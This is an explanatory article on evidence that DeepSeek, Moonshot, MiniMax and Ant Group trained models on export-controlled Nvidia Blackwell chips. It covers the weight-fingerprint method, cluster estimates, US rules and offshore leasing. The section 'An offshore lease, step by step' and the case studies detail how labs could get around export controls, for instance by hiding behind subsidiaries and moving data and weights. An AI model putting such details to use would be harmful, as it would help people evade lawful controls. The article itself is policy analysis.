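# How Chinese AI labs could have reached Nvidia's Blackwell chips: the routes cited after Will DePue's November 2026 findings

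## What did Will DePue find, and what does it leave open about access?

The Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group appear to have created their newest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which no one may ship to China without a US government license. The evidence comes from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs. He published it on 12 November 2026 in the nonprofit's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. It consists of numerical traces in the models that identify a type of chip. The traces don't show where the chips were or how the companies came to use them.

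An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia, the dominant maker, sells. Two generations of Nvidia's accelerators matter here. Hopper includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20, and its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, has limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022, according to *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026). Chinese companies may buy the older H200 under conditions that include a 25% tariff, according to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), although Deccan Herald reported in February 2026 that those conditions were holding up shipments. Blackwell chips, by contrast,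 need an export license, which is permission from BIS to send a controlled item to a given country or company, or for a given use. Unemployment Labs found no report of any such license for the Blackwell types it identified.

Suspicion of DeepSeek and Moonshot predates DePue's work. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official alleged that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal their use, but at least one remained. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, made a similar allegation about Moonshot, citing US intelligence sources. Neither published technical evidence.

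### How a model's weights record the chip that created them

The six models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the learned numbers, or weights, for anyone to download. Before training adjusts the weights, software sets their starting values with a pseudorandom number generator, whose output looks random but is fully determined by one input, the seed. A GPU speeds this up by dividing the work among many parallel threads. In PyTorch, the popular software framework that DePue examined, a large enough initialization uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Owen lists totals of 270,336 threads for the H100 SXM, H200 and H800, which have 132 SMs; 303,104 for the B200 and B300, which have 148; and 311,296 for the GB200 and GB300, which have 152.

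The number of threads determines where each starting value goes. In simplified form, the first thread on an H100 fills position 1 and then position 270,337, while on a B200 it fills position 1 and then position 303,105. The same seed therefore puts the same numbers in different places on the two chips. Training overwrites most of this arrangement, but weights reserved for symbols that never appeared in training keep their starting values almost exactly, and many other weights stay faintly correlated with their starting values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best matched the traces left in each model, then tested it on weights he had excluded from the search.

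With that many attempts, some combinations will match by luck. Unemployment Labs calculated that the best lucky match should score about 8 sigma, meaning about 8 standard deviations from the typical chance result. For the six models, the best evidence scores between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method's results also matched the developer's disclosure in all 24 cases where a developer had disclosed its hardware. One was Nemotron-3 Ultra, which Nvidia trained partly on the GB200 and which shows the 152-core pattern.

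DePue also reran the initialization of two models on real chips, with results reported in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026). Standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting values with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 regenerated all 13 rows that had survived training. DePue put the checking code and samples of the weights on GitHub so others could repeat part of the work, but as of 16 November no outside group had confirmed all of it.

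DePue found one other way to produce the same pattern. AMD's MI300X, a rival accelerator, produces the same layouts if an engineer configures it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. The two makers' chips differ slightly in how they perform one calculation, which allows a test. Owen reports that the two makers' results differ on 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and that the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none. The test could not settle the matter for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for those, because a lab would have had to set up a whole cluster (a group of chips linked to work as one machine) in an unusual way. Using the MI300X would not help the labs much anyway, since the US also restricts its export to China.

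### The models and the timing

The table gives the main readings from Unemployment Labs. The method cannot distinguish between Hopper chips that have 132 cores, so the H800 entries are based on the labs' own disclosures.

| Lab | Model | Released | Chip that created the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Hopper (H800, per DeepSeek) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | Blackwell B200 or B300 |
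| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Hopper (H800, per Moonshot) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Hopper (H800, per Moonshot) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | Hopper |
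| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | Blackwell B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | Hopper |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 |

The six Blackwell models probably did not come from six separate training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with some further training. The table also leaves out Kimi K2.7-Code, a hybrid that Moonshot posted six weeks before K3. Its weights are Hopper-era except for a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot and DeepSeek therefore each seem to have used both kinds of Blackwell hardware, so a single batch of identical machines would not explain all the findings at either lab.

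Access also began earlier than release dates suggest, because a model's starting weights are set before training. If DeepSeek's V4 runs took about two months, as DePue's estimates assume, the company was using Blackwell chips by early 2026 at the latest. Any explanation of how it got them has to account for access by then.

Many Chinese labs show no such change. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba (the Qwen series), Zhipu (GLM), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops models, reports that it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", which use specialized chips other than GPUs, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the weights. But a Hopper match is weak evidence about what other chips a lab has, because it identifies only the hardware behind one model. The same company could be using Blackwell chips for something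 it has not published.

### How many chips the runs needed

DePue estimated the size of five of the training runs from the models' own specifications. The first step is the total amount of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), which in many current models is a small share of the total. The second step divides that amount by what one chip can deliver over the length of the run:

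number of GPUs ≈ training compute ÷ (chip throughput × 35% × length of run)

The 35% is utilization, the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. In an example with invented numbers, training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip rated at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 35% utilization for 75 days, performs about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations. The run would need roughly 1,600 such chips, or twice as many to finish in half the time.

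Unemployment Labs assumed runs of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and arrived at these figures:

| Training run | Fewest GPUs | Best estimate | Most GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

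DePue checked his formula against DeepSeek-V3. It gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. The match is close, but it covers only one model, from a lab that publishes unusually full details. The ranges in his findings are much wider, with the top of each at least eight times the bottom, and 18 times for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, DeepSeek had disclosed its token counts, while DePue had to estimate them for the other labs. Much of the uncertainty about V4-Flash must therefore come from the length and efficiency of the training run.

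Antipov, writing four days after publication, gives about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, about 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for the five runs together, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250, so DePue may have revised the report in the meantime. Antipov's higher numbers for the two individual models still fall inside the original ranges, and DePue expresses little confidence in any of the estimates.

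The cost estimate uses a price of roughly $70,000 per GPU. DePue took this from a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, then being installed at a Malaysian site for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the largest of the five clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million, and all five together more than half a billion dollars. Those sums cover only the final training runs, and DePue thinks the labs' total spending on export-controlled GPUs probably runs into billions. They are also purchase prices. Renting the same chips for three months would cost much less, so the estimate cannot be treated as the labs' actual spending until someone establishes whether they bought or rented the chips.

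### What the fingerprint cannot show

The pattern identifies only the hardware that created the starting weights. A lab could generate those on one machine and train the model on another, so Unemployment Labs says the finding supports the inference that Blackwell chips did the training but does not prove it. The inference looks fairly safe, because initialization is normally the first step of the training job, and in all 24 test cases the fingerprint matched the hardware the developer had named. However, Kimi K2.7-Code shows that a lab does sometimes combine parts made on different generations of chip.

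Even with better statistics, the weights could not show where the chips were. B200s in Malaysia and Inner Mongolia both have 148 cores and turn the same seed into the same arrangement of numbers. The weights would also be the same whether the lab owned the chip, rented it by the month or borrowed it from an affiliate.

DePue therefore does not claim that anyone broke export law. A Chinese company that uses chips over a network while they stay in a data center abroad has not imported them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that this practice, known as offshore compute or remote access, was a legal way around the controls in August 2026, and that a US agency was mapping it. A Blackwell chip physically in China, however, would have needed a license, and nobody has reported one.

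### How the news coverage supplied the routes

Journalists offered two explanations, smuggling and remote access, and both were already in the news. On 11 November, the day before DePue published, Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The article responded to a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company. Megaspeed rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and US authorities suspect it of also smuggling some chips into China.

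The routes differ in whether they involve diversion, which means sending chips to an end user or country other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities. The end user is the company that will actually use the chips, whoever is named on the order. Smuggling chips into China involves diversion by definition, but renting them need not. A Malaysian operator could truthfully declare its purchase, install the chips where it promised, and then sell computing time to a Chinese lab without diverting any chips.

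TechCrunch covered the report on 13 November under a headline saying "export-banned" chips were behind China's most powerful models. As Owen points out, its article said the labs trained on those chips, which went further than DePue had. The same day, Emergent presented the cost of the largest cluster as a cost per lab. On 14 November, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* called it an open secret that Blackwell chips reach China, "whether physically or virtually". That phrase covers both routes without giving evidence for one over the other.

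By 16 November the emphasis had moved towards renting. Antipov raised it as a lawful possibility, especially in Southeast Asia. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) also pointed to overseas data centers, under a headline about a "$12 Billion Supply Network". That sum is roughly twenty times DePue's estimate for the five clusters, so it must describe something much larger than the training runs.

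Two further numbers, both credited to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, indicated the scale of the routes. The earliest article known to have printed the first was published by TechCrunch on 13 November. In Owen's paraphrase, it gave an estimate of 275,000 Nvidia accelerators "imported to Malaysia in 2024 and 2025". TechCrunch cited this as evidence that offshore data centers are a popular source of computing power for Chinese firms. But the estimate covers all accelerators imported to Malaysia, regardless of who used them, and some may have left the country. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, found signs in customs records that chips were smuggled onward from Malaysia.

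It is unclear when the second number, roughly 2 million advanced chips that reached China by concealment, first appeared. It is also far above other published figures. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts the cumulative allegations of diverted or missing chips at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit used to add up chips of different strength. An accelerator twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two, so a total in H100e can't be compared directly with a count of chips.

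The training runs are small compared with any of these totals. The upper end of DePue's best estimates, 9,250 GPUs for all five runs, is about 3% of the accelerators counted as entering Malaysia and less than half a percent of 2 million. Either route could have supplied the four labs with a small fraction of its volume, so the size of the flows cannot show which one they used.

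## How do Chinese labs use Blackwell chips in data centers outside China?

Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent a Blackwell chip from a foreign owner without a US license, though it needed one to buy the chip anywhere in the world. On that date, BIS brought in a rule that also restricts large rentals. All six models with a Blackwell fingerprint were already public by then, so the older law applied while the labs were making them.

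### Why a Chinese company could not simply buy the chips abroad

The first US controls on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, covered shipments to China and Macau, so a Chinese company could still have a subsidiary in another country buy the chips and run them in a data center there. BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were doing this.

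Since then, an exporter has needed a license to send the chips to any country if it knows they are going to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. An exporter would need a license to ship to a Singaporean subsidiary of DeepSeek, for example, just as it would to ship to DeepSeek itself. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their models there.

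US export law applies to these sales even when the buyer, the seller and the factory are all foreign. Under the foreign direct product rule, goods made in a foreign factory are subject to that law if they are the product of certain US technology or software. The rule covers Nvidia's advanced chips, most of which are made in Taiwan.

Much depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard explains in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. But a buyer whose real owners are hard to trace may still pass as non-Chinese, which is one reason it matters who really owns Megaspeed.

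### Why the same company could rent them

BIS knew in 2023 that Chinese companies could also use chips through the cloud. It did not restrict this, but asked for comments on whether it should and on how a cloud provider could tell that a customer was developing a powerful model.

In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The controls apply to items that change location or hands, whereas a cloud customer sends in data and instructions and gets results back while the chip stays in its rack. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) accordingly describes offshore cloud use by Chinese customers as "generally permitted",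 subject to end-use restrictions and screening against sanctions lists.

In a May 2025 policy statement on end-use restrictions, BIS (2025) warned that a company might need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train models for customers headquartered in China. A provider that turned over chips it already had for that purpose might also need a license, as might Americans who supported the work. But a license was required only if they knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider whose Chinese customer was training an ordinary chatbot or coding model did not need a license on these grounds.

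The statement still gave foreign cloud providers reason to worry. According to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded*, it referred specifically to them, whereas earlier rules and guidance had mentioned only American providers. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements, for training models that could support those uses, even if the company had broken no rule. A listing could ruin a business that depends on a steady supply of Nvidia hardware.

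The legality of past rentals is not quite settled, even for ordinary commercial models. BIS defines a transfer within a country as a change in end use or end user. If a landlord hands an entire cluster to one Chinese lab for several years, someone could argue that the lab has become the end user and that the landlord therefore needed a license under the 2023 rule. The 2009 opinion supports the opposite view, since the landlord is selling a service and keeps the chips. In its new rule, BIS made assertions about the legal status of past deployments of this kind. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Most accounts from before the new rule treat the leases as lawful, but a lease could have been unlawful if the customer, the purpose or the terms were unusual.

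### The easing for the H200 did not help

In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped denying licenses by default for some chip exports to China and began to consider applications case by case. The change covered the H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, but not Blackwell.

Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and the recipient had to screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. BIS was therefore regulating remote access to H200s inside China months before it did the same for Blackwells in Malaysia.

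China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. These chips would not explain DePue's findings even if all of them arrived, because a model started on an H200 has a Hopper fingerprint.

### An offshore lease, step by step

The arrangement begins when a company outside China orders servers in its own name, usually from a server maker that builds them with Nvidia's chips. The seller has to find out where the buyer is headquartered and whether anything suggests a forbidden end use. Before November 2026, a genuinely Malaysian, Indonesian or Japanese company could pass this check and import Blackwells without a US license.

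The servers then need a building with enough power and cooling. A different company can own the building, and that company may well be Chinese. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A building is not a controlled item, but a Chinese operator has to be careful about its role in the server purchase, because BIS counts a Chinese company as a party to the sale if it is the purchaser, a consignee (the party that receives the goods) or the end user.

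The lab then leases servers for a fixed period, either directly or through a foreign subsidiary or an intermediary. Using a subsidiary does not change the lab's position under US law, because the ultimate parent is still in China, and a lawful rental would not require one. But a local company can open accounts and sign contracts more easily, and it keeps the lab's name out of the paperwork.

The lab must then get its training data to the servers. The data for a text model is small enough to send over a network. A token is about four bytes of English text, so a training set of 30 trillion tokens takes up about 120 terabytes (TB). A connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry that in a little over a day. Images and video take up far more space, so a lab with a lot of them may prefer to send disks.

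Engineers can start and supervise the training run from China. The model acquires its fingerprint during this run on the rented chips. Training proceeds as it would in China, except that the company renting out the chips is responsible for fixing any hardware delays or faults.

Finally, the lab copies the finished weights, which are much smaller than the training data, back to China. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and the same connection could carry it in under a quarter of an hour. No US control in force prevented this. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have controlled certain model weights, but BIS never enforced it. Once the weights are in China, the lab can run the model on whatever chips it has there and end the lease without losing the model.

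### The hard drives of 2025

The best-documented example of the whole process is from March 2025. Four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that month, each with 15 hard drives in their luggage, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. Their company had rented 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, where they meant to process the data and build a model. AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) adds that they planned to take the finished models back to China.

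The engineers carried the drives because sending so much data over the internet without attracting attention would have been slow. They split the drives among four people to avoid alarming Malaysian customs. Tom's Hardware puts the total at 4.8 petabytes (4,800 TB), which assumes that each drive held 80 TB. The largest conventional hard drives then on sale held less than half that, so 80 TB may instead be the amount each engineer carried. The total would then be 320 TB, still more than twice the size of the text in the example above.

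For an earlier training job at the same data center, the company's Singapore-registered subsidiary had signed the rental agreement. After Singapore tightened its oversight of AI technology exports, the Malaysian operator asked its client to register a company in Malaysia to avoid scrutiny. If the subsidiary had tried to buy the 300 servers, the seller would have needed a US license, but renting them required only an operator willing to deal with it.

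Servers of this kind usually hold eight GPUs, so 300 of them would contain about 2,400. That is close to DePue's best estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, the two largest Blackwell runs. But the reports don't identify the company or the type of chip, and the trip was about a year before the release of the first of the models DePue linked to Blackwell. The trip shows that a Chinese developer could arrange a cluster of the right size abroad, but it isn't evidence about any of the four labs.

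Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. It also told AFP that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. Later in 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for US high-performance chips, according to The Decoder. The permits apply to exporting the chips or moving them through the country, so they make smuggling harder but do not affect a tenant who uses the chips in Malaysia.

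### From 300 servers to 36,000 chips

Later reports describe much bigger deals, and specify Blackwell. None of the Chinese customers in this table is among DePue's four labs.

| Chinese user | Location | Owner or operator of the chips | Blackwell chips | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | A company in Jakarta | About 2,300 | Late 2025 |
| Tencent | Mainly Japan | Datasection | A large part of 15,000 | December 2025 |
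| ByteDance | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 planned | March 2026 |

The smallest of these cases involves INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. It gained the use of 32 racks of GB200s, each with 72 GPUs, for a total of 2,304, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which also draws on the Wall Street Journal. DePue estimates the same cluster size for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose fingerprint fits the GB200. If a little-known startup could get this many GPUs by late 2025, a lab as prominent as DeepSeek or Moonshot could presumably have done so in time to train the models released in 2026.

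Tencent's arrangement with Datasection involves an intermediary. Datasection was a Japanese marketing services company until it moved into AI infrastructure in 2024. It owns the chips Tencent uses and runs the data center near Osaka that houses them, according to Benzinga (2025). Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips* quotes the Financial Times, which reported that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer. According to the newspaper, people familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent, dealing through a third party. Datasection's direct contracts might therefore not have named a Chinese company.

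The ByteDance project, from which DePue took his price per chip, is larger than the other two together. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. In its account of the story, Reuters wrote that ByteDance wanted them for research and development outside China and to serve customers around the world. Aolani would buy the systems from Aivres, which builds servers with Nvidia chips, and would own and operate them. The plan would cost more than $2.5 billion if it went ahead, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia.

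Reuters noted that Aolani operated about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. The project would multiply that by about 25. A firm of that size could hardly finance such an order without a very large customer already committed to it, so ByteDance's money probably made the purchase possible. The legal difference between buying and renting looks thinnest in cases like this, because the operator owns the chips but one Chinese company's demand determines whether it buys them.

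Reuters refers to the chips as B200s, while Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes 500 racks of GB200s. The numbers fit GB200s, because 36,000 chips in 500 systems is 72 per system, the number in a GB200 rack. The fingerprint of any model started on these machines would differ depending on the chip.

The project also gives a sense of how little hardware DePue's findings require. His best estimates for the five training runs add up to 6,600 to 9,250 GPUs, which is 18 to 26% of the chips planned for this one customer:

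6,600 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 18%  
9,250 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 26%

Even at the top of DePue's ranges, the runs would need 27,000 GPUs in total, or 75% of the project. That total assumes all the runs happened at once. If labs trained at different times, they could have used the same machines in turn, and the largest single run, at 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs, would be a better guide to the hardware needed. That run would take up no more than 42 of the 500 racks.

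The comparison shows that the labs could have rented all the computing power they needed from one or two mid-sized data center operators, without any of the concealment that smuggling requires. It doesn't show that any of the four labs trained in this cluster. According to the reports, ByteDance is the cluster's user, and the build-out was still only planned in March 2026. DeepSeek released its V4 models the following month, so it must have trained them somewhere else.

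### Should the US have allowed it?

Nvidia is the most prominent defender of these arrangements. It told the press that ByteDance could lawfully use the Malaysian cluster as long as its builders had complied with US export controls. Nvidia has a financial interest in these arrangements because when Aolani buys 36,000 chips, Nvidia makes the same sale as it would to a Chinese buyer. The rent goes to a firm outside China.

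There is also a security case for renting chips to Chinese labs rather than selling them to China outright. The hardware stays in a country that the US can pressure, the data center operator can cut off a customer, and the customer does not build up a stock of chips it can use for years. If American suppliers refused the business, others might take it. During the consultation on the 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on a similar warning from a constituent that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by broad restrictions. BIS replied that it shared the concern about disadvantaging US companies but had to balance it against national security.

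Host countries have reasons to welcome the trade. Malaysia's ministry said in 2025 that data centers there "are free to make their own commercial decisions", but that circumventing export controls was illegal.

The US government took the opposite view in November 2026. BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on physical shipments. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), argues that remote computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, including cyber-espionage and weapons development. US lawmakers had raised similar worries about Tencent's deal in Japan, according to the OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025).

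The argument against letting Chinese labs rent chips abroad is strongest for training. A data center's owner can switch off the servers but can't take back a model that the customer has already copied to China, and that model is just as capable as one trained in Beijing. BIS justified its 2023 controls largely by the danger of what Chinese companies might train, so it is hard to see why the chips' location should have mattered so much.

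Renting chips abroad works less well for running a model than for training one. A company that serves millions of users needs chips every day, and the data center's owner or a foreign government could interrupt the service. A military user would also have reason not to send sensitive data through someone else's data center. Keeping the chips out of China therefore still limited what Chinese companies could do with them, even if it did little to prevent a two- or three-month training run.

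## What does the estimate of 275,000 accelerators imported to Malaysia count?

The estimate counts every Nvidia accelerator that entered Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, so it isn't evidence of smuggling. It is only weak evidence of rentals to Chinese companies, since many other customers use chips in Malaysia. Juniewicz studied shipments from Malaysia to China and found about $3.2 billion of servers that China recorded but Malaysia did not. If those were all AI servers, they held between 46,000 and 128,000 chips, depending on the price.

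### Where the number comes from

The figure of 275,000 is known only from press coverage, which credits it to Epoch AI. Owen's account of the TechCrunch article gives the period but no customs source or price per chip. The figure most likely comes from Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, an online tool that estimates which countries the world's AI chips end up in. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the tool in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November, two days before TechCrunch published its article. They report that 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022, and about 10% to China.

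Customs agencies record goods by broad product code and value, and no code is reserved for Nvidia accelerators. Anyone who wants a number of chips from customs data has to work it out roughly like this:

number of chips ≈ value of imports × share that is AI hardware ÷ price per chip

The share and the price are both matters of judgment. The 275,000 chips would be worth about $9.4 billion at $34,000 each, or about $19 billion at the $70,000 that DePue used. The "$12 Billion Supply Network" in Outlook India's headline comes to about $44,000 for each of the 275,000 chips, so it may refer to the same imports, though the match could be a coincidence.

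The unit is also somewhat uncertain. The press coverage refers to accelerators, but Epoch AI often measures computing power in H100-equivalents. In the largest smuggling case Epoch AI lists, about 80,000 chips were equivalent to 141,000 H100s. If the 275,000 figure is in H100-equivalents, it would represent about 156,000 physical accelerators with the same mix of chips.

### Taiwan's exports as a check

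Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so Taiwan's export records give a rough idea of how much hardware reached Malaysia. In spring 2025 an X user, @kakashiii111, used those records to compile a series that the technology press described as GPU imports. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*, Nenni's forum repost of the original thread. The later figures come from TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*.

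| Period | Exports from Taiwan to Malaysia |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $817 million |
| 2023 | $1.28 billion |
| 2024 | $4.88 billion |
| January and February 2025 | About $1.75 billion (by subtraction) |
| March 2025 | $1.96 billion |
| April 2025 | $2.74 billion |

The Taiwanese series totals about $11.3 billion from January 2024 to April 2025. If all of that were AI servers at $31,000 to $34,000 a chip, Malaysia would have received more than 330,000 accelerators in those 16 months. The estimate of 275,000 for all of 2024 and 2025 therefore doesn't look inflated. It may be lower because Epoch AI assumed a higher price per chip or left out some of the goods in the series.

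There would be good reason to leave some shipments out of the estimate. Taiwan's public trade database groups goods under broad headings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The heading for computer systems covers both cheap notebooks and Nvidia's most expensive servers, while accelerators and graphics cards sold separately come under a heading for computer parts.

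The published numbers also differ. For March 2025, Tom's Hardware put exports of computer systems at $1.87 billion and TrendForce put them at $2.40 billion, while the "GPU" series gives $1.96 billion. The systems and GPU series probably cover different goods, because they are far apart in earlier years. In March 2023, exports of computer systems were $3.4 million, while the growth rate given for the GPU series implies about $56 million.

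The surge of early 2025 still looks real, and it has a possible innocent explanation. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI chips and policy, noticed the jump in the data and suggested that buyers might be rushing to import chips before the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted chip exports to most of the world, took effect on 15 May. He also suggested that companies were processing the hardware in Malaysia before shipping it elsewhere.

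More than 40% of the $11.3 billion in imports arrived in 2024, when most of the AI chips Nvidia shipped were still Hopper or older. A large share of the 275,000 accelerators were therefore probably too old to explain the Blackwell fingerprint in DePue's findings.

### Who could be using them

Malaysia has a large data center industry with many customers who aren't Chinese. TrendForce (2025) describes Microsoft's first Malaysian cloud region, which has three data centers and followed a $2.2 billion investment. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, was developing a 275-acre data center site. Alibaba Cloud, which is Chinese, had just opened its third data center in the country.

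Some chips also enter Malaysia only as components for servers that are then exported. Super Micro, an American server maker, began shipping from new production lines in the southern state of Johor at the end of 2024, with capacity for up to 5,000 server racks a month. Most of those racks presumably hold ordinary servers, but at 72 GPUs per rack, 275,000 accelerators would fit in about 3,800 racks, less than one month's maximum output. A chip installed in a server in Johor and then shipped to a customer in Europe would still count as an import to Malaysia.

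Malaysia also has enough electricity for most of the chips to have stayed there. Grunewald calculates that about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, which Epoch AI puts at about 80,000 chips, would need over 100 megawatts of data center capacity. At that rate, 275,000 chips would need at least 340 megawatts. Malaysia had about 1,300 megawatts of data center capacity in mid-2025 and another 3,000 under development, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). Older servers were already using much of the existing capacity, but most of the imported chips could still have fit.

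A single importer can also supply both renters and smugglers. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. That is about half the Malaysian estimate, though some of the chips may have arrived before 2024 or gone to other countries.

### How two countries' records can reveal onward shipments

To look for chips that left Malaysia, Juniewicz compared mirror statistics, the records that two countries keep of the same trade. When a company ships $10 million of servers from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record a $10 million export and Chinese customs a $10 million import. If China's total is much higher than Malaysia's, some goods reached China without appearing in Malaysia's records as server exports to China.

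For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is $3.2 billion, or 84% of China's figure.

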